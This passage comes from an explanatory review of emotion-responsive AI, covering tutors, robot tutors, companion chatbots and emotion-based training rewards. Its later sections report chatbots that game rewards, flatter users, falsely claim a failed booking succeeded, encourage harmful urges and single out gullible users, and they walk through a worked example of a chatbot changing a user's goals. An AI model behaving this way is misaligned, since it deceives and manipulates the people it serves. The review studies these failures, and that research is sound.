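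In the coding experiment's example without steering, the desperation vector became more active as Claude's own attempts failed the tests. In the steering experiments, the researchers changed the vector directly. The coding experiment did not vary the user's tone, although the Romanian news agency Mediafax reported that a desperate tone from the user made Claude more likely to take shortcuts.

A user's desperation could still have a similar effect. A message from a user facing eviction activated the desperation vector just before the model replied. But the model represents the current speaker's emotion and the other speaker's along different directions, and the calm vector was active when it answered one user's frantic message. Steering may also work differently in other models. In a test with only four prompts, Usman found that a "pressure" vector raised the probability of choosing a shortcut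 from 51.8% to 58.7% in a model with 2 billion parameters, but lowered it from 15.8% to 11.8% in a smaller model.

Sofroniew and colleagues describe Claude as having "functional emotions", meaning that it expresses itself and behaves somewhat like a person influenced by an emotion, and that internal representations of emotion concepts help cause this. They do not claim that the model feels anything, and they leave open whether an AI system could. They also found no lasting emotional state. These representations mostly tracked whichever emotion was relevant to the next few words, whether it belonged to the assistant, the user or a fictional character.

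### Separating the correction from the tone

An angry correction gives a model information about an error, but the tone may also change the model's next answer. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) examines 849 messages from users who had challenged an agent's account of its work. About 40% expressed dissatisfaction, but fewer than 1% were abusive. Some dissatisfied users also gave useful details, such as that the build was still broken after they reran it with a new checkpoint. Comparing angry and calm users in real conversations can't isolate the effect of tone, because angry users may have harder problems or describe them in more detail.

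A controlled test would start from conversations in which the model has made a known error. Every version of the user's next message would contain the same correction, such as "The total is wrong when the list contains a negative number." The versions would differ only in one added sentence, which could be polite, irritated, furious or unemotional. The unemotional sentence should be as long as the others, to control for the effect of adding text.

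*Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (2025) uses three levels of anger that could serve as a scale. Its simulator writes the user's whole message, but this test should generate only the extra sentence, which must not add information about the task. For example, "This is the third time!" would be unsuitable because it reveals that earlier attempts failed.

A second set of messages would replace the correction with "That answer is wrong." Suppose the model then fixed the following shares of errors:

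| Content of the message | Unemotional | Angry |
|---|---|---|
| "That answer is wrong" | 40% | 36% |
| Specific correction | 80% | 70% |

In this invented example, anger lowers the success rate by 4 or 10 points, while the specific correction raises it by 34 or 40. Someone who compared only the unemotional vague message with the angry specific one would see a gain of 30 points and might attribute it to the anger.

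Hidden tests can show whether the model fixed the error, took a shortcut or broke something else. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also have their judge look for superficial fixes, where the model announces a change but doesn't make it. Researchers should make some of the users' corrections wrong to measure whether anger makes the model abandon correct answers.

The test needs many different sentences for each tone and several hundred tasks. If tone changes the result on 15% of tasks, as in the earlier example, about 460 tasks would give an 80% chance of detecting an average effect of 5 percentage points. With an open model, researchers could also record the emotion vectors during the test to see whether angry messages activate a representation of desperation, and whether the model takes more shortcuts when they do.

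## Whether responding to emotion improves the interaction

A system that responds to its users' emotions can improve an interaction by making people like the system more, use it for longer, do better at the task, or feel better afterwards. Researchers often measure one of these outcomes and describe the result as a better interaction, but one can improve without the others. A student may like an easy tutor but learn little from it, and someone may use a chatbot every evening without becoming less lonely.

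Evidence about one outcome is therefore weak evidence about the others. The heart reactions in Meta's live test show at most that users liked a message. Scores from simulated users measure none of the four outcomes, because no real person takes part.

The choice of control group also matters. Besides detecting emotions, a tutor that responds to them usually gives encouragement that the ordinary version does not. If students learn more from it, the encouragement alone may be the reason, and the tutor could have encouraged every student without using a camera to detect emotions.

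### Tutors that respond to boredom and frustration

Tutoring programs offer good evidence about task success because researchers can test students before and after tutoring. In *I Feel Your Pain*, D'Mello, Blanchard and colleagues reviewed studies up to about 2014, including their own experiment with the program Affective AutoTutor.

AutoTutor teaches subjects such as physics and computer literacy through conversation. The affective version looks for boredom, confusion and frustration in the student's answers, face and body movements. An animated tutor then responds with encouragement, using a suitable tone and a matching expression. If a student seems confused, for example, the tutor attributes the confusion to the difficulty of the material and tells the student to keep going.

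The researchers randomly assigned 84 students to two 30-minute sessions with either the affective or the ordinary version. Students who knew little about the subject learned more with the affective version, but only in the second session. Students who already knew a lot learned less with it in the first session. Learning gains grew from the first session to the second with the affective version and levelled off with the ordinary one. Students who used the affective version also did better on transfer tests, which require applying what they learned to new problems.

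Encouragement may help a struggling beginner but get in the way of someone who wants to move on, though the experiment did not test this explanation. An hour of tutoring shows little about what would happen over a school year. Since the ordinary version offered no emotional support, the experiment can't separate the effect of detecting students' emotions from the effect of the support itself.

Two other tutors in the review show that students don't always learn more from the tutor they prefer. One estimated students' emotions from the time and number of steps they needed to solve a problem, and sent them motivational messages. The 80 learners in the experiment preferred this tutor to the ordinary version but did not learn more from it.

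The other, GazeTutor, used an eye tracker to detect when students stopped paying attention, which often happens before they get bored. It then told them to look back at the screen and repeated what they had missed. In an experiment with 48 learners, this improved their answers to deep-reasoning questions, although they did not report feeling more motivated or engaged. Students with high scholastic aptitude benefited most, while those with low aptitude learned somewhat less than with the ordinary version.

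Unpleasant feelings can also accompany learning. In two experiments, with 63 and 76 learners, an animated tutor and an animated fellow student contradicted each other about the flaws in a piece of research. Learners who were confused by the contradictions did substantially better on later tests, but the contradictions had no effect on learners who were not confused. The researchers controlled who saw the contradictions but not who became confused, so the confused learners may have been paying more attention. Still, the result fits Picard's view that people pass through confusion as they learn. D'Mello and colleagues distinguish productive confusion, which a learner can resolve with some effort, from hopeless confusion.

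*Affecting Off-Task Behaviour* (2016) describes an experiment with a closer comparison, because both groups received feedback. One group's feedback took account of the students' emotions, while the other's depended only on their performance. The first group was off task significantly less often. Its students were also less bored and learned more, but neither difference was statistically significant.

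Correctly identifying a student's emotion may not be enough for a tutor to choose a response. D'Mello and colleagues explain that students can be bored because the work is too easy, because it is too hard, or because they see no point in it. Telling bored students that mathematics is useful addresses only the last cause. In one experiment they cite, this message led low-ability students to value the subject less, apparently because they found it threatening. Nearly all the strategies in their review worked better for some students or some material than for others.

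### Robots that learn from children's faces

AutoTutor's designers wrote its rules in advance. Two later robot tutors from the MIT Media Lab instead learned their behavior through reinforcement learning, with a reward based on the child's measured affect. Both used Tega, a furry robot the size of a teddy bear.

Gordon, Spaulding and colleagues (2016), in *Affective Personalization of a Social Robot Tutor for Children's Second Language Skills*, put the robot in three preschool classrooms, where children aged 3 to 5 played a tablet game that taught Spanish words. Software estimated each child's valence from their face, on a scale from −100 to 100, and their engagement, from 0 to 100. The reward was

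reward = 0.4 × (valence + 100) / 2 + 0.6 × engagement

The robot would receive a reward of 54 points for a child with a valence of 20 and an engagement of 50. If the child cheered up and the valence rose to 60, the reward would rise to 62. After each task, the robot could do nothing or express one of six emotional states, for instance by laughing, yawning or looking frustrated.

The control robot also measured and responded to the children's emotions, but it kept its starting policy, which mostly mirrored the child's mood. The experiment therefore tested whether learning from emotion helps, not whether detecting it does.

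The study lasted two months, with up to seven sessions of several minutes each. Gordon and colleagues recruited 34 children but excluded seven who completed fewer than three sessions and nine who were still learning English and did not follow the robot's spoken directions. This left nine children in each group. Between the first and last sessions, average valence rose by 7 points with the learning robot and fell by 18 points with the control robot, a significant difference (p = 0.025). In the last session alone, valence did not differ significantly between the groups. The children learned some of the Spanish words, mainly those the game repeated most often, but the researchers did not compare learning between the groups.

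The same software supplied both the reward and the main result, so a robot that had learned to cause expressions the software misread as happy would have looked like a success. The result would be more convincing if human observers who did not know which robot each child had met had also rated the children's mood.

The learning robot may also have benefited from random exploration. It picked a random response 75% of the time in the first session and 25% from the third session on. The starting policy tended towards negative emotions when a child was wrong or off task, and the robot's sad behaviour sharply lowered children's valence. If the control robot followed this policy without exploring, random choices alone could have made the learning robot more cheerful. The learned policies were still changing when the study ended.

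Park, Grover and colleagues (2019), in *A Model-free Affective Reinforcement Learning Approach to Personalization*, included learning in the reward. Their robot told picture-book stories to children aged 4 to 6 who were bilingual or learning English, asked questions along the way, and then invited each child to retell the story. It used the results to choose later books, with the reward

reward = 0.5 × engagement + 0.5 × learning

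Both parts of the reward ran from −100 to 100. The engagement part was positive if the child answered the robot's question and negative otherwise. It increased with how active the child's face was relative to that child's usual range, which measures arousal rather than valence. The learning part was 100 if the child's retelling repeated a phrase with an unfamiliar word and fairly difficult grammar, and −100 if it repeated nothing from the story. A child who was very excited and answered the question but repeated nothing would give the robot a total of 0, so the robot could not get a positive reward just by being entertaining.

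Sixty-seven children from three schools took part over three months. Those with a robot met it once a week for six to eight sessions. The researchers tested the children on 25 unfamiliar words from the stories by asking them to pick the right picture out of four, so guessing would give an error rate of 75%.

| Group | Children | Errors before | Errors after |
|---|---|---|---|
| No robot | 23 | 79% | 75% |
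| Robot with a fixed series of books | 22 (two left early) | 75% | 61% |
| Robot that chose books for each child | 22 | 74% | 51% |

The two robot groups differed by two or three words out of 25, or 0.69 standard deviations (p = 0.028). Children with the personalised robot also had higher skin conductance, a measure of sweating, and leaned towards the robot more often. Park and colleagues interpret this as greater engagement. But these children also leaned back more often, and their skin conductance was already higher during the greeting, which was the same for both groups. They may have been looking forward to the story, or some children may simply sweat more.

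This is better evidence than the preschool study, because Park and colleagues compared what the children in each group learned and also tested a group with no robot. But it doesn't show that the affective part of the reward contributed. The personalised robot also tracked each child's vocabulary and grammar, while the fixed series of books adapted to neither. Choosing books by language level alone might have worked just as well. Park and colleagues could have tested this with a third robot rewarded only for learning.

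### Chatbots, loneliness and attachment

Trials of chatbots more often measure loneliness and dependence than success at a task. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI in which 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with a chatbot. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three modes (text, neutral voice or engaging voice) and one of three conversation types (personal, non-personal or open-ended). They measured loneliness, social interaction with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

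The revised version of the paper reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions. Roughly 327 people were assigned to text and to each of the two voices, so a simple comparison between any two of these groups would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.2 standard deviations. Large average effects of the chatbot's voice are therefore unlikely, but small ones are possible.

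Fang and colleagues also found that people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes. The researchers did not assign the amount of use, so heavy use may have made people lonelier, or lonely people may have used the chatbot more. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether having one is better or worse than having none.

None of the chatbots in the trial learned from the participants' feelings, and the researchers set the engaging voice in advance. The results therefore don't show whether training on users' emotions would make people more or less lonely.

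*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports randomised trials with 3,534 people that changed a chatbot's behaviour more directly. The researchers used steering, the technique Anthropic applied to Claude's emotion vectors, to control how strongly it tried to form a relationship with the user. They measured how much people enjoyed the conversations (liking) separately from how much they wanted to continue them (wanting).

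People liked the relationship-seeking chatbots at first but enjoyed them less over the four weeks, even as they showed growing signs of attachment and became more likely to say they would seek AI companionship in future. Using the chatbots had no discernible benefit for their psychosocial health. Return visits are therefore a poor measure of enjoyment, and neither return visits nor enjoyment is a reliable measure of wellbeing.

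Moderately relationship-seeking chatbots were the most enjoyable and produced the most attachment. A developer who looked only for extreme relationship-seeking might therefore miss the version most likely to make users attached.

Other experiments have found short-term benefits. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review, describes research in which talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness more than watching YouTube, writing a journal or talking to a task-focused AI assistant. The effect was about as large as that of talking to a human stranger, and appeared both after single conversations and over a week. The researchers attribute the reduction in loneliness to users "feeling heard".

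The comparison with the task-focused assistant is the most useful because it rules out the possibility that any conversation with a chatbot would have the same effect. But a companion and an assistant differ in many ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the companion's responses to emotion.

Results also depend on what the chatbot replaces. In another study in the review, daily texting with a randomly assigned person reduced loneliness more than daily texting with an AI companion. The comparison may have favored the human pairs, because they had met briefly in person beforehand and the chatbot may not have remembered earlier conversations.

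A six-week study found that students assigned a wellness companion app had better emotional and general wellbeing than students without it. Since the other students had no comparable daily activity, the difference could come from regular reflection or from expecting the app to work.

These short-term benefits are compatible with the four-week results, because someone can feel less lonely after every conversation and still be as lonely at the end of the month as at the start.

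Longer use may also reduce contact with other people. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports that sustained AI companionship predicts less human interaction and, through that, lower wellbeing. This does not establish that companionship causes the decline, because people whose social lives are already shrinking may turn to a chatbot.

*CMU Researchers Study Risks of AI Companionship* (Lindahl, 2026) describes research at Carnegie Mellon University on how such attachments develop, including to general-purpose chatbots that people first used for other things. The researchers are examining court documents from cases of alleged harm and simulating long conversations. Court cases can show how an attachment became harmful, but not how often this happens. The team hopes to eventually detect harmful attachment early enough to warn the user or change the chatbot's replies.

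### Whether the sensing makes a difference

Researchers need at least three groups to find out whether detecting emotion helps. One group gets support when the system detects an emotion, another gets the same amount of support at random moments, and the last gets none. Suppose test scores improve by 15 points in the first group, 14 in the second and 10 in the third. Support then adds 4 points, and timing it by detected emotion adds only 1 more. Researchers who compared only the first and last groups might credit emotion detection with all 5.

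Two of the experiments that D'Mello and colleagues review have a control of this kind, and neither found a significant overall benefit from sensing.

One study tested UNC-ITSPOKE, a physics tutoring program that monitors students' voices and words for uncertainty. When a student gave a correct answer but sounded unsure, the program added an explanation or further questions. Researchers randomly assigned 72 students to get this extra teaching when they sounded unsure, at random points, or not at all. The first group learned slightly more than the other two, but the difference was not statistically significant. Students who received more adaptive responses learned more, but the researchers did not control how many each student received, so this correlation is weaker evidence than the comparison between groups.

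Burleson and Picard (2007) tested an animated companion with 61 children aged 11 to 13 who were solving the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle that involves moving discs between pegs. For some children, the companion copied their facial expressions and posture after a four-second delay. It also swayed more when they pressed harder on the mouse, and its skin reddened when sensors detected arousal. For the others, its movements came from recordings of typical participants in earlier trials. Within each group, some children heard encouraging messages, for example that the mind grows stronger with effort, and others heard messages about the task.

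Neither the mirroring nor the encouragement had a significant effect on the children's perseverance, frustration, motivation or bond with the companion. In a later exploratory analysis, girls who received both reported less frustration than girls who received only one. But each group had only seven or eight girls, and the researchers had examined many outcomes, so the difference could easily be a coincidence.

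Both experiments were too small to rule out a useful effect. With 24 learners per group, the physics experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was about 0.8 standard deviations or larger. For the effect of mirroring in the puzzle experiment, the threshold was about 0.7. Detecting a more plausible difference of 0.3 would require about 175 people per group.

The physics tutor also often failed to detect uncertainty, which gave it fewer chances to help. False detections make it harder to show that responding to uncertainty works better than random timing. For example, if extra explanations help only when students are unsure, and students are unsure about 30% of their correct answers, then about three of every ten randomly timed explanations will help. With a perfect detector, all ten would help, but with a detector whose detections are correct 60% of the time, only six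 would. The advantage over random timing then falls from seven useful explanations to three. A failed experiment might therefore succeed with a better detector.

However, support can work without any sensing. In another experiment in the review, 93 people studied the United States Constitution and Bill of Rights. Researchers told some of them to imagine they were applying for a copy-editing job and had to check the text for errors. These learners felt more positive and learned more than people who received no special instructions. They also learned more than people who checked for errors without imagining the job, so error-checking alone doesn't explain the benefit. A follow-up with 138 learners again found that the technique improved mood and learning. The program gave everyone in a group the same instruction, whatever they were feeling.

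An experiment with false heartbeats gives another reason to be cautious about crediting the sensor with a benefit. Researchers played learners a heartbeat, at either a normal or a faster rate, and told them it was their own. The sound contained no information about the learners' bodies, yet on difficult questions both groups learned more than people who heard no heartbeat, and the rate made no difference.

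Neither robot study had a control that isolated the effect of sensing emotion. Gordon and colleagues' control robot also responded to each child's emotions, while Park and colleagues' control condition used a fixed series of books, regardless of the child's affect or ability. A suitable control would have been a robot that adapted to each child's own vocabulary but used another child's emotional readings.

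The two large chatbot trials don't isolate the effect of sensing emotion either. The steering experiments come closer, because they set how strongly the chatbot sought a relationship regardless of how the user felt at the time. They show the effect of directing this behaviour at everyone, but they had no group in which the chatbot adjusted it to the user's distress. Sensing is also harder to test in a chatbot than in a tutor with a camera, because the message that shows the user's distress usually contains the request too, and researchers can't hide one without hiding the other. They could instead give two groups equally warm replies on average, matching the warmth to the user's distress in one group and varying it at random in the other.

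## Whether emotional rewards distort what a system learns

A system that learns from people's feelings can earn more reward without getting better at its job. The reward may measure how pleasant a reply is when the designers wanted the reply to be useful. The system may exploit surface features that often accompany good reactions but do not cause them. It may also change the person's mood or preferences, if that is the easiest way to get a good reaction.

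### Three mechanisms

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether a mole that has changed shape needs attention. The user would be relieved to read "Moles often change, so try not to worry" and frightened to read "See a doctor this week." A reward based on those emotions would favor the worse advice, even if a sensor read both reactions perfectly. In most conversations the useful reply is also the welcome one, so the harm occurs when the two conflict, as with bad news, corrections and refusals. If they conflict in 5% of conversations, a chatbot could choose the wrong reply in all of those and still be right 95% of the time.

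Meta's chatbot learned to say "bye" because farewells often came at the end of conversations that users had enjoyed. *AffectGPT-RL* (2026) reports a similar fault in a model that describes people's emotions. The scoring method ignored synonyms, and each extra word gave the model another chance to match the correct answer, so it learned to write long lists of emotion words. Both are cases of reward hacking, although the second model's reward came from a scoring formula rather than people's reactions.

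The system can also change what the person wants. Suppose a fitness chatbot earns reward whenever its user sounds pleased. The user wants to run a marathon and is disappointed each time she misses a training session. The chatbot can help her train, or it can persuade her that the marathon was never important, so that missing a session no longer disappoints her. Helping earns 0.5 now and 0.3 from each of her next four messages, while persuading her to give up earns 0.2 now and 0.6 from each of the next four. With a discount factor of γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts, so helping returns more, 0.5 to 0.2. With γ = 0.95, later rewards count too, and persuading her to give up returns more, 2.31 to 1.56.

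Designers need to count later reactions if they want to reward advice that takes time to help, but this also rewards the chatbot for changing what the user wants. Setting the discount factor γ to 0, so that only the immediate reaction counts, doesn't fully remove the problem, because a joke or a compliment can improve someone's mood within a single reply.

The chatbot may change what the runner wants, but the evaluation comes from an annotator who reads the conversation later and has no decision to make about the marathon. The chatbot also earns no reward from the annotator's mood over the following weeks. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, add that a model usually knows nothing about the annotator who will judge it, so it can't target that person's weaknesses. It can only learn tricks that work on annotators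 in general, such as making wrong answers sound convincing. Annotators lose much of this protection if they chat with the model themselves, because their messages then reveal what pleases them.

### Ratings and reactions from real users

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a failure that involved thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are deliberate evaluations, so the case bears only indirectly on emotional signals. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company began to withdraw the update three days later.

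The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data. One change added a reward based on users' ratings. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that users' ratings sometimes favour agreeable replies. It did not describe an experiment that removed the ratings and kept the other changes, so it is unclear how much the ratings contributed.

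OpenAI's automated tests had looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update. The user trial was unlikely to catch the problem because it relied on the same kind of approval that the new reward encouraged.

Facebook's news feed used emotional reactions more directly. Merrill and Oremus (2021) reported in the Washington Post article *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* that from 2017 Facebook's ranking formula counted each emoji reaction, including the angry face, as five likes. In 2019 the company's data scientists confirmed that posts with many angry reactions were especially likely to contain misinformation, toxic content or low-quality news. Facebook reduced the weight of anger in stages and set it to zero in September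 2020. Its data scientists found that users then saw less misinformation and graphic violence, and were no less active.

Facebook's formula ranked posts rather than training a chatbot, and it rewarded strong feelings of any kind, whereas most of the systems described so far reward pleasant ones. Still, Facebook promoted harmful posts partly because of the number its designers had assigned to an emotion, and any emotional reward needs such a number.

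### Manipulation of simulated users

Williams and colleagues studied what a chatbot would learn if users gave good ratings to harmful replies. They used language models to simulate users in four kinds of conversation:

| Situation | What earned good ratings | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| A user tells a chatbot therapist about a harmful urge, such as taking drugs | Support for the urge | To encourage drug use, violence and theft |
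| A user wants to book a ticket, but the booking tool returns an error the user can't see | No mention of the error | To claim that the booking had succeeded |
| A user hesitates over a harmful choice, such as trying smoking | A good experience after making the harmful choice | To leave out the risks, so that more users made that choice |
| A user asks a political question that reveals an opinion | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

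The researchers started with a safety-trained version of Llama 3 that almost always behaved well, except in some conversations about harmful choices. Harmful behaviour appeared after a few rounds of training. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also learned it.

The conversations about harmful choices show most clearly how a system can earn reward by changing a person. The chatbot's advice changed what the simulated users did, which changed how they felt when they rated its next reply. But the researchers acknowledge that this setup is unrealistic, because the simulator assumed users who made the harmful choice would enjoy it.

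In these experiments, every user rewarded the harmful behaviour. The researchers then repeated the therapy experiment with as little as 2% of users doing so. These users' background descriptions implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The chatbot learned to encourage their harmful urges while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. Most users would have given it bad ratings if it had encouraged everyone, so it got the highest ratings by distinguishing between the two groups. The result held even when the descriptions did not say that these users were gullible.

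Williams and colleagues also trained on conversations of up to ten turns and found no more harmful behaviour than with one or two turns. However, training was unstable on the longer conversations, so this is weak evidence about whether counting later reactions makes manipulation worse.

No real users took part, and the researchers chose situations where they expected trouble. The experiments show that a chatbot can learn to exploit users who reward harmful replies, but not how many real users would reward such replies. The feedback also came from explicit ratings, and a person can withhold a thumbs-up from a reply they enjoy but think irresponsible. A smile or a cheerful message, however, may reward the chatbot before the person has thought about the reply.

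### Emotion scores and undeserved agreement

Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, because they trained chatbots on a simulated user's emotion score, as RLVER does. They studied what a chatbot learns when some users secretly want to hear that they did nothing wrong. They counted 123 such users among RLVER's 500 simulated users (24.6%), compared with 66 in RLVER's own category for users who want agreement, so they probably used a broader definition.

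They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the same model as in RLVER, with the share of these validation-seeking users set to 0%, 12%, 24.6% or 50%. The chatbot could not see what any user wanted. The researchers then tested it on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on who was in the wrong. Readers had blamed the poster in half the posts. They counted how often the chatbot endorsed the poster, meaning it said the poster was not in the wrong and did not mention any fault of theirs.

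Before training, the chatbot endorsed 34% of the writers whom readers had blamed. After training without validation-seeking users, it endorsed 34% to 36%. Each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of validation-seeking users raised the endorsement rate by 3 to 4 points, depending on which of two language models judged the replies. Both models' judgments closely matched those of human annotators on a sample of 150 replies.

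Asking the chatbot for honesty barely reduced this effect. In the versions trained with 24.6% or 50% validation-seeking users, endorsement of blamed authors rose by an average of 13 points when the post contained no request, and by 11 points when the author asked the chatbot to say directly if they were in the wrong.

The chatbot might have become worse at recognising fault, or it might have recognised fault as well as before but endorsed people more readily. Zhang and colleagues separated these possibilities with two quantities from signal-detection theory:

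d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of blameless authors the chatbot endorses, and F is the share of blamed authors it endorses. The function z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, with 50% at zero. A higher d′ means the chatbot distinguishes the two groups better, and a lower c means it endorses people more readily.

The original model endorsed 61% of blameless authors and 34% of blamed ones (d′ = 0.69, c = 0.07). Raising the share of validation-seeking users from 0% to 50% lowered c by about 0.46 but did not lower d′, so the chatbot had learned to be more lenient with everyone. If d′ stays the same, that drop in c raises endorsement to 77% for blameless authors and 52% for blamed ones.

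When the researchers told the chatbot during training what each user wanted, the outcome changed. The chatbot endorsed almost everyone who wanted validation, whether or not they were at fault, and became stricter with blamed authors who wanted something else. This resembles the targeting that Williams and colleagues found. A chatbot may become too agreeable with everyone if it can't tell users apart, but if it can, it may limit its worst behaviour to the users who reward it. Chatbots that remember earlier conversations have more information for telling users apart.

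These results come from one main family of chatbots and one family of simulated users. Endorsement also rose in a smaller experiment with Llama 3.1, but one Llama version trained without validation-seeking users became more agreeable too, so the mix of users didn't explain the whole increase.

### Training on warm text

Chatbots that learn from emotional rewards often become warmer, as Meta's and RLVER's did. If warmth itself makes a model less accurate, emotional rewards could reduce accuracy even when no user wants false agreement.

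In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (*Nature*, 2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher tested the effect of warmth using supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to imitate example replies. They used no reward and did not train on anyone's emotions, real or simulated. They instructed GPT-4o to rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies from 1,617 real conversations in a warmer style without changing the meaning or facts. They then fine-tuned five models, from Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters to GPT-4o, on the warm replies.

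The tests covered general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medical questions. According to the abstract, the warm models' error rates were 10 to 30 percentage points higher than those of the original models. However, the average increase on questions without any added context was 7.4 points, so the upper end of that range can apply only to some models and conditions. The researchers also added statements about the user's feelings, relationship to the chatbot or mistaken beliefs:

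| Added to the question | Extra errors by the warm models |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 points |
| Any of three emotions | 8.9 points |
| Sadness | 11.9 points |
| Admiration for the chatbot or deference to it | 5.2 points |
| A false belief about the answer | 11.0 points |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 points |

The effect of sadness is the most worrying, because sad people may be especially likely to look for a warm chatbot. Anger and happiness did not change the gap significantly. The figures for false beliefs include errors the warm models would have made anyway. In that part of the analysis, the gap was 6.8 points on questions with no false belief or emotion, so greater willingness to agree with the user accounts for only about 4 of the 11 points.

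Fine-tuning can damage a model whatever style it teaches, so as a control, Ibrahim and colleagues fine-tuned three of the five models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a direct, concise and emotionally neutral "cold" style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. They made fewer errors than the warm models in every condition, and the difference was significant in 79% of conditions. Most warm models also kept their scores on general knowledge and mathematics, so they had not simply become less capable.

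The warm and cold replies may have differed in more than warmth, because the instructions for the warm style also asked for reassurance and validation of users' feelings. A model might learn from such replies to validate users' beliefs as well. If so, a friendly style without validation might do less harm.

### A reply and a partial replication

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, dispute the explanation and argue that fine-tuning on chat data makes models worse at factual tests because the training conversations differ from the test questions. For their main evidence, they added a control that Ibrahim and colleagues did not include, fine-tuning three models of about 8 billion parameters on 15,870 conversations from the same source, once with the original replies and once with warm rewrites.

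On the three question-answering tests that both studies used, accuracy changed as follows:

| Test | Original replies (Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek) | Warm replies (Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | −2, −5, −14 points | −6, −9, −5 points |
| Common falsehoods | −9, −9, −3 points | −9, −6, −2 points |
| Medical questions | −2, −3, −10 points | −3, −4, −9 points |

The average loss was about 6 points in both cases, so warmth did not further reduce accuracy in these models overall, although results varied by model.

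The two controls produced different results, but the experiments also differed. Shi and colleagues' models processed about five times as many conversations, at twice the learning rate used for Ibrahim and colleagues' open models. Heavier fine-tuning makes damage unrelated to tone more likely. Shi and colleagues' models were also all small, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues' cold control used larger ones. In Ibrahim and colleagues' experiments, only the smallest model lost general knowledge after warm training. Most likely, fine-tuning alone can explain such losses in small models, but not why the larger models lost accuracy only when they learned a warm style.

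Shi and colleagues also provide less evidence about sycophancy. The original models already gave the sycophantic answer more than 90% of the time on their test, so warmth could not raise the rate much.

Some of their other results support the earlier study. When they gave Llama 3.1 the warm-style instructions from the *Nature* study without any fine-tuning, its accuracy fell from 74% to 58% on common falsehoods and from 55% to 43% on medical questions. GPT-4o mini's accuracy on general knowledge fell from 73% to 62%, though the test required an exact match and may have marked some reworded answers as wrong. But Llama's mathematics score rose from 39% to 65%, possibly because the detailed instructions helped it organise its reasoning.

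In another experiment, Shi and colleagues fine-tuned the models on 4,803 examples that resembled the test questions more closely. Training on warm replies then changed accuracy on the three tests in the table by no more than 3 points. But all three models scored 9 to 23 points lower on a test of honesty, which measures whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. When the researchers matched the tone to the subject, using warm replies only for emotional support, honesty rose by 20 points in one model and fell by 6 and 8 points in the others. Training data that resembles the test questions can therefore preserve factual accuracy even when honesty declines.

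### The case against blaming emotional rewards

A defender of emotional rewards could answer that careless designers gave them too much weight and tested the results badly. OpenAI's account fits this, since a stronger signal had previously limited sycophancy, which the company had no test for. Zhang and colleagues' results also offer some support, because a chatbot that learned from emotion scores did not become more lenient when none of its simulated users wanted undeserved validation. However, some members of the public do want it, and designers can't exclude them as they can in a simulator.

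Ordinary preference labels also produce sycophancy. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) explains that a reward model can learn from labels to score replies higher when they mirror the user's views, and that training then makes such replies more common. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), Shapira, Benade and Procaccia show mathematically that sycophancy increases when sycophantic replies are overrepresented among a model's high-scoring replies. Suppose 30 of a model's 100 replies agree with a user's mistake, but 5 of the 10 highest-scoring replies do. If training makes the model imitate those ten, its rate of agreement moves from 30% towards 50%, whether the scores come from annotators or from smiles.

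Zhang and colleagues came closest to comparing an emotional reward with an ordinary one. They replaced the emotion score with another language model's rating of the whole conversation. That model's instructions did not mention agreement, and its input left out the user's hidden wishes and emotion score. Among blamed authors who asked for honesty, the gap in endorsement between chatbots trained with 50% and 0% validation-seeking users was 13 points with the rating and 17 points with the emotion score. Most of the distortion therefore doesn't require an explicit emotional reward. But the rating model's input included the users' pleased or displeased messages, and its ratings correlated at 0.76 with the emotion scores. Annotators who saw only the chatbot's replies would not have had this information. None of these studies compared training the same model on users' emotions with training it on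 standard preference labels.

Defenders of emotional rewards can also cite Wang and colleagues' report that models trained with RLVER kept their other skills. Shi and colleagues found mixed results when they ran a similar check with an empathy reward. A language model judged how well each reply understood and addressed the user's feelings, and the reward gave less weight to length and general quality. No real or simulated user reacted to the replies. After training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score for empathetic counselling rose from 3.59 to 3.92 out of 5. Its mathematics score stayed at 87%, and its medical score rose from 61% to 63%. But its accuracy on general knowledge fell from 35% to 29%, and its score for honesty under pressure fell from 26% to 20%. This was a single training run, and the honesty test had only 125 questions, so the 6-point drop amounts to seven or eight answers.

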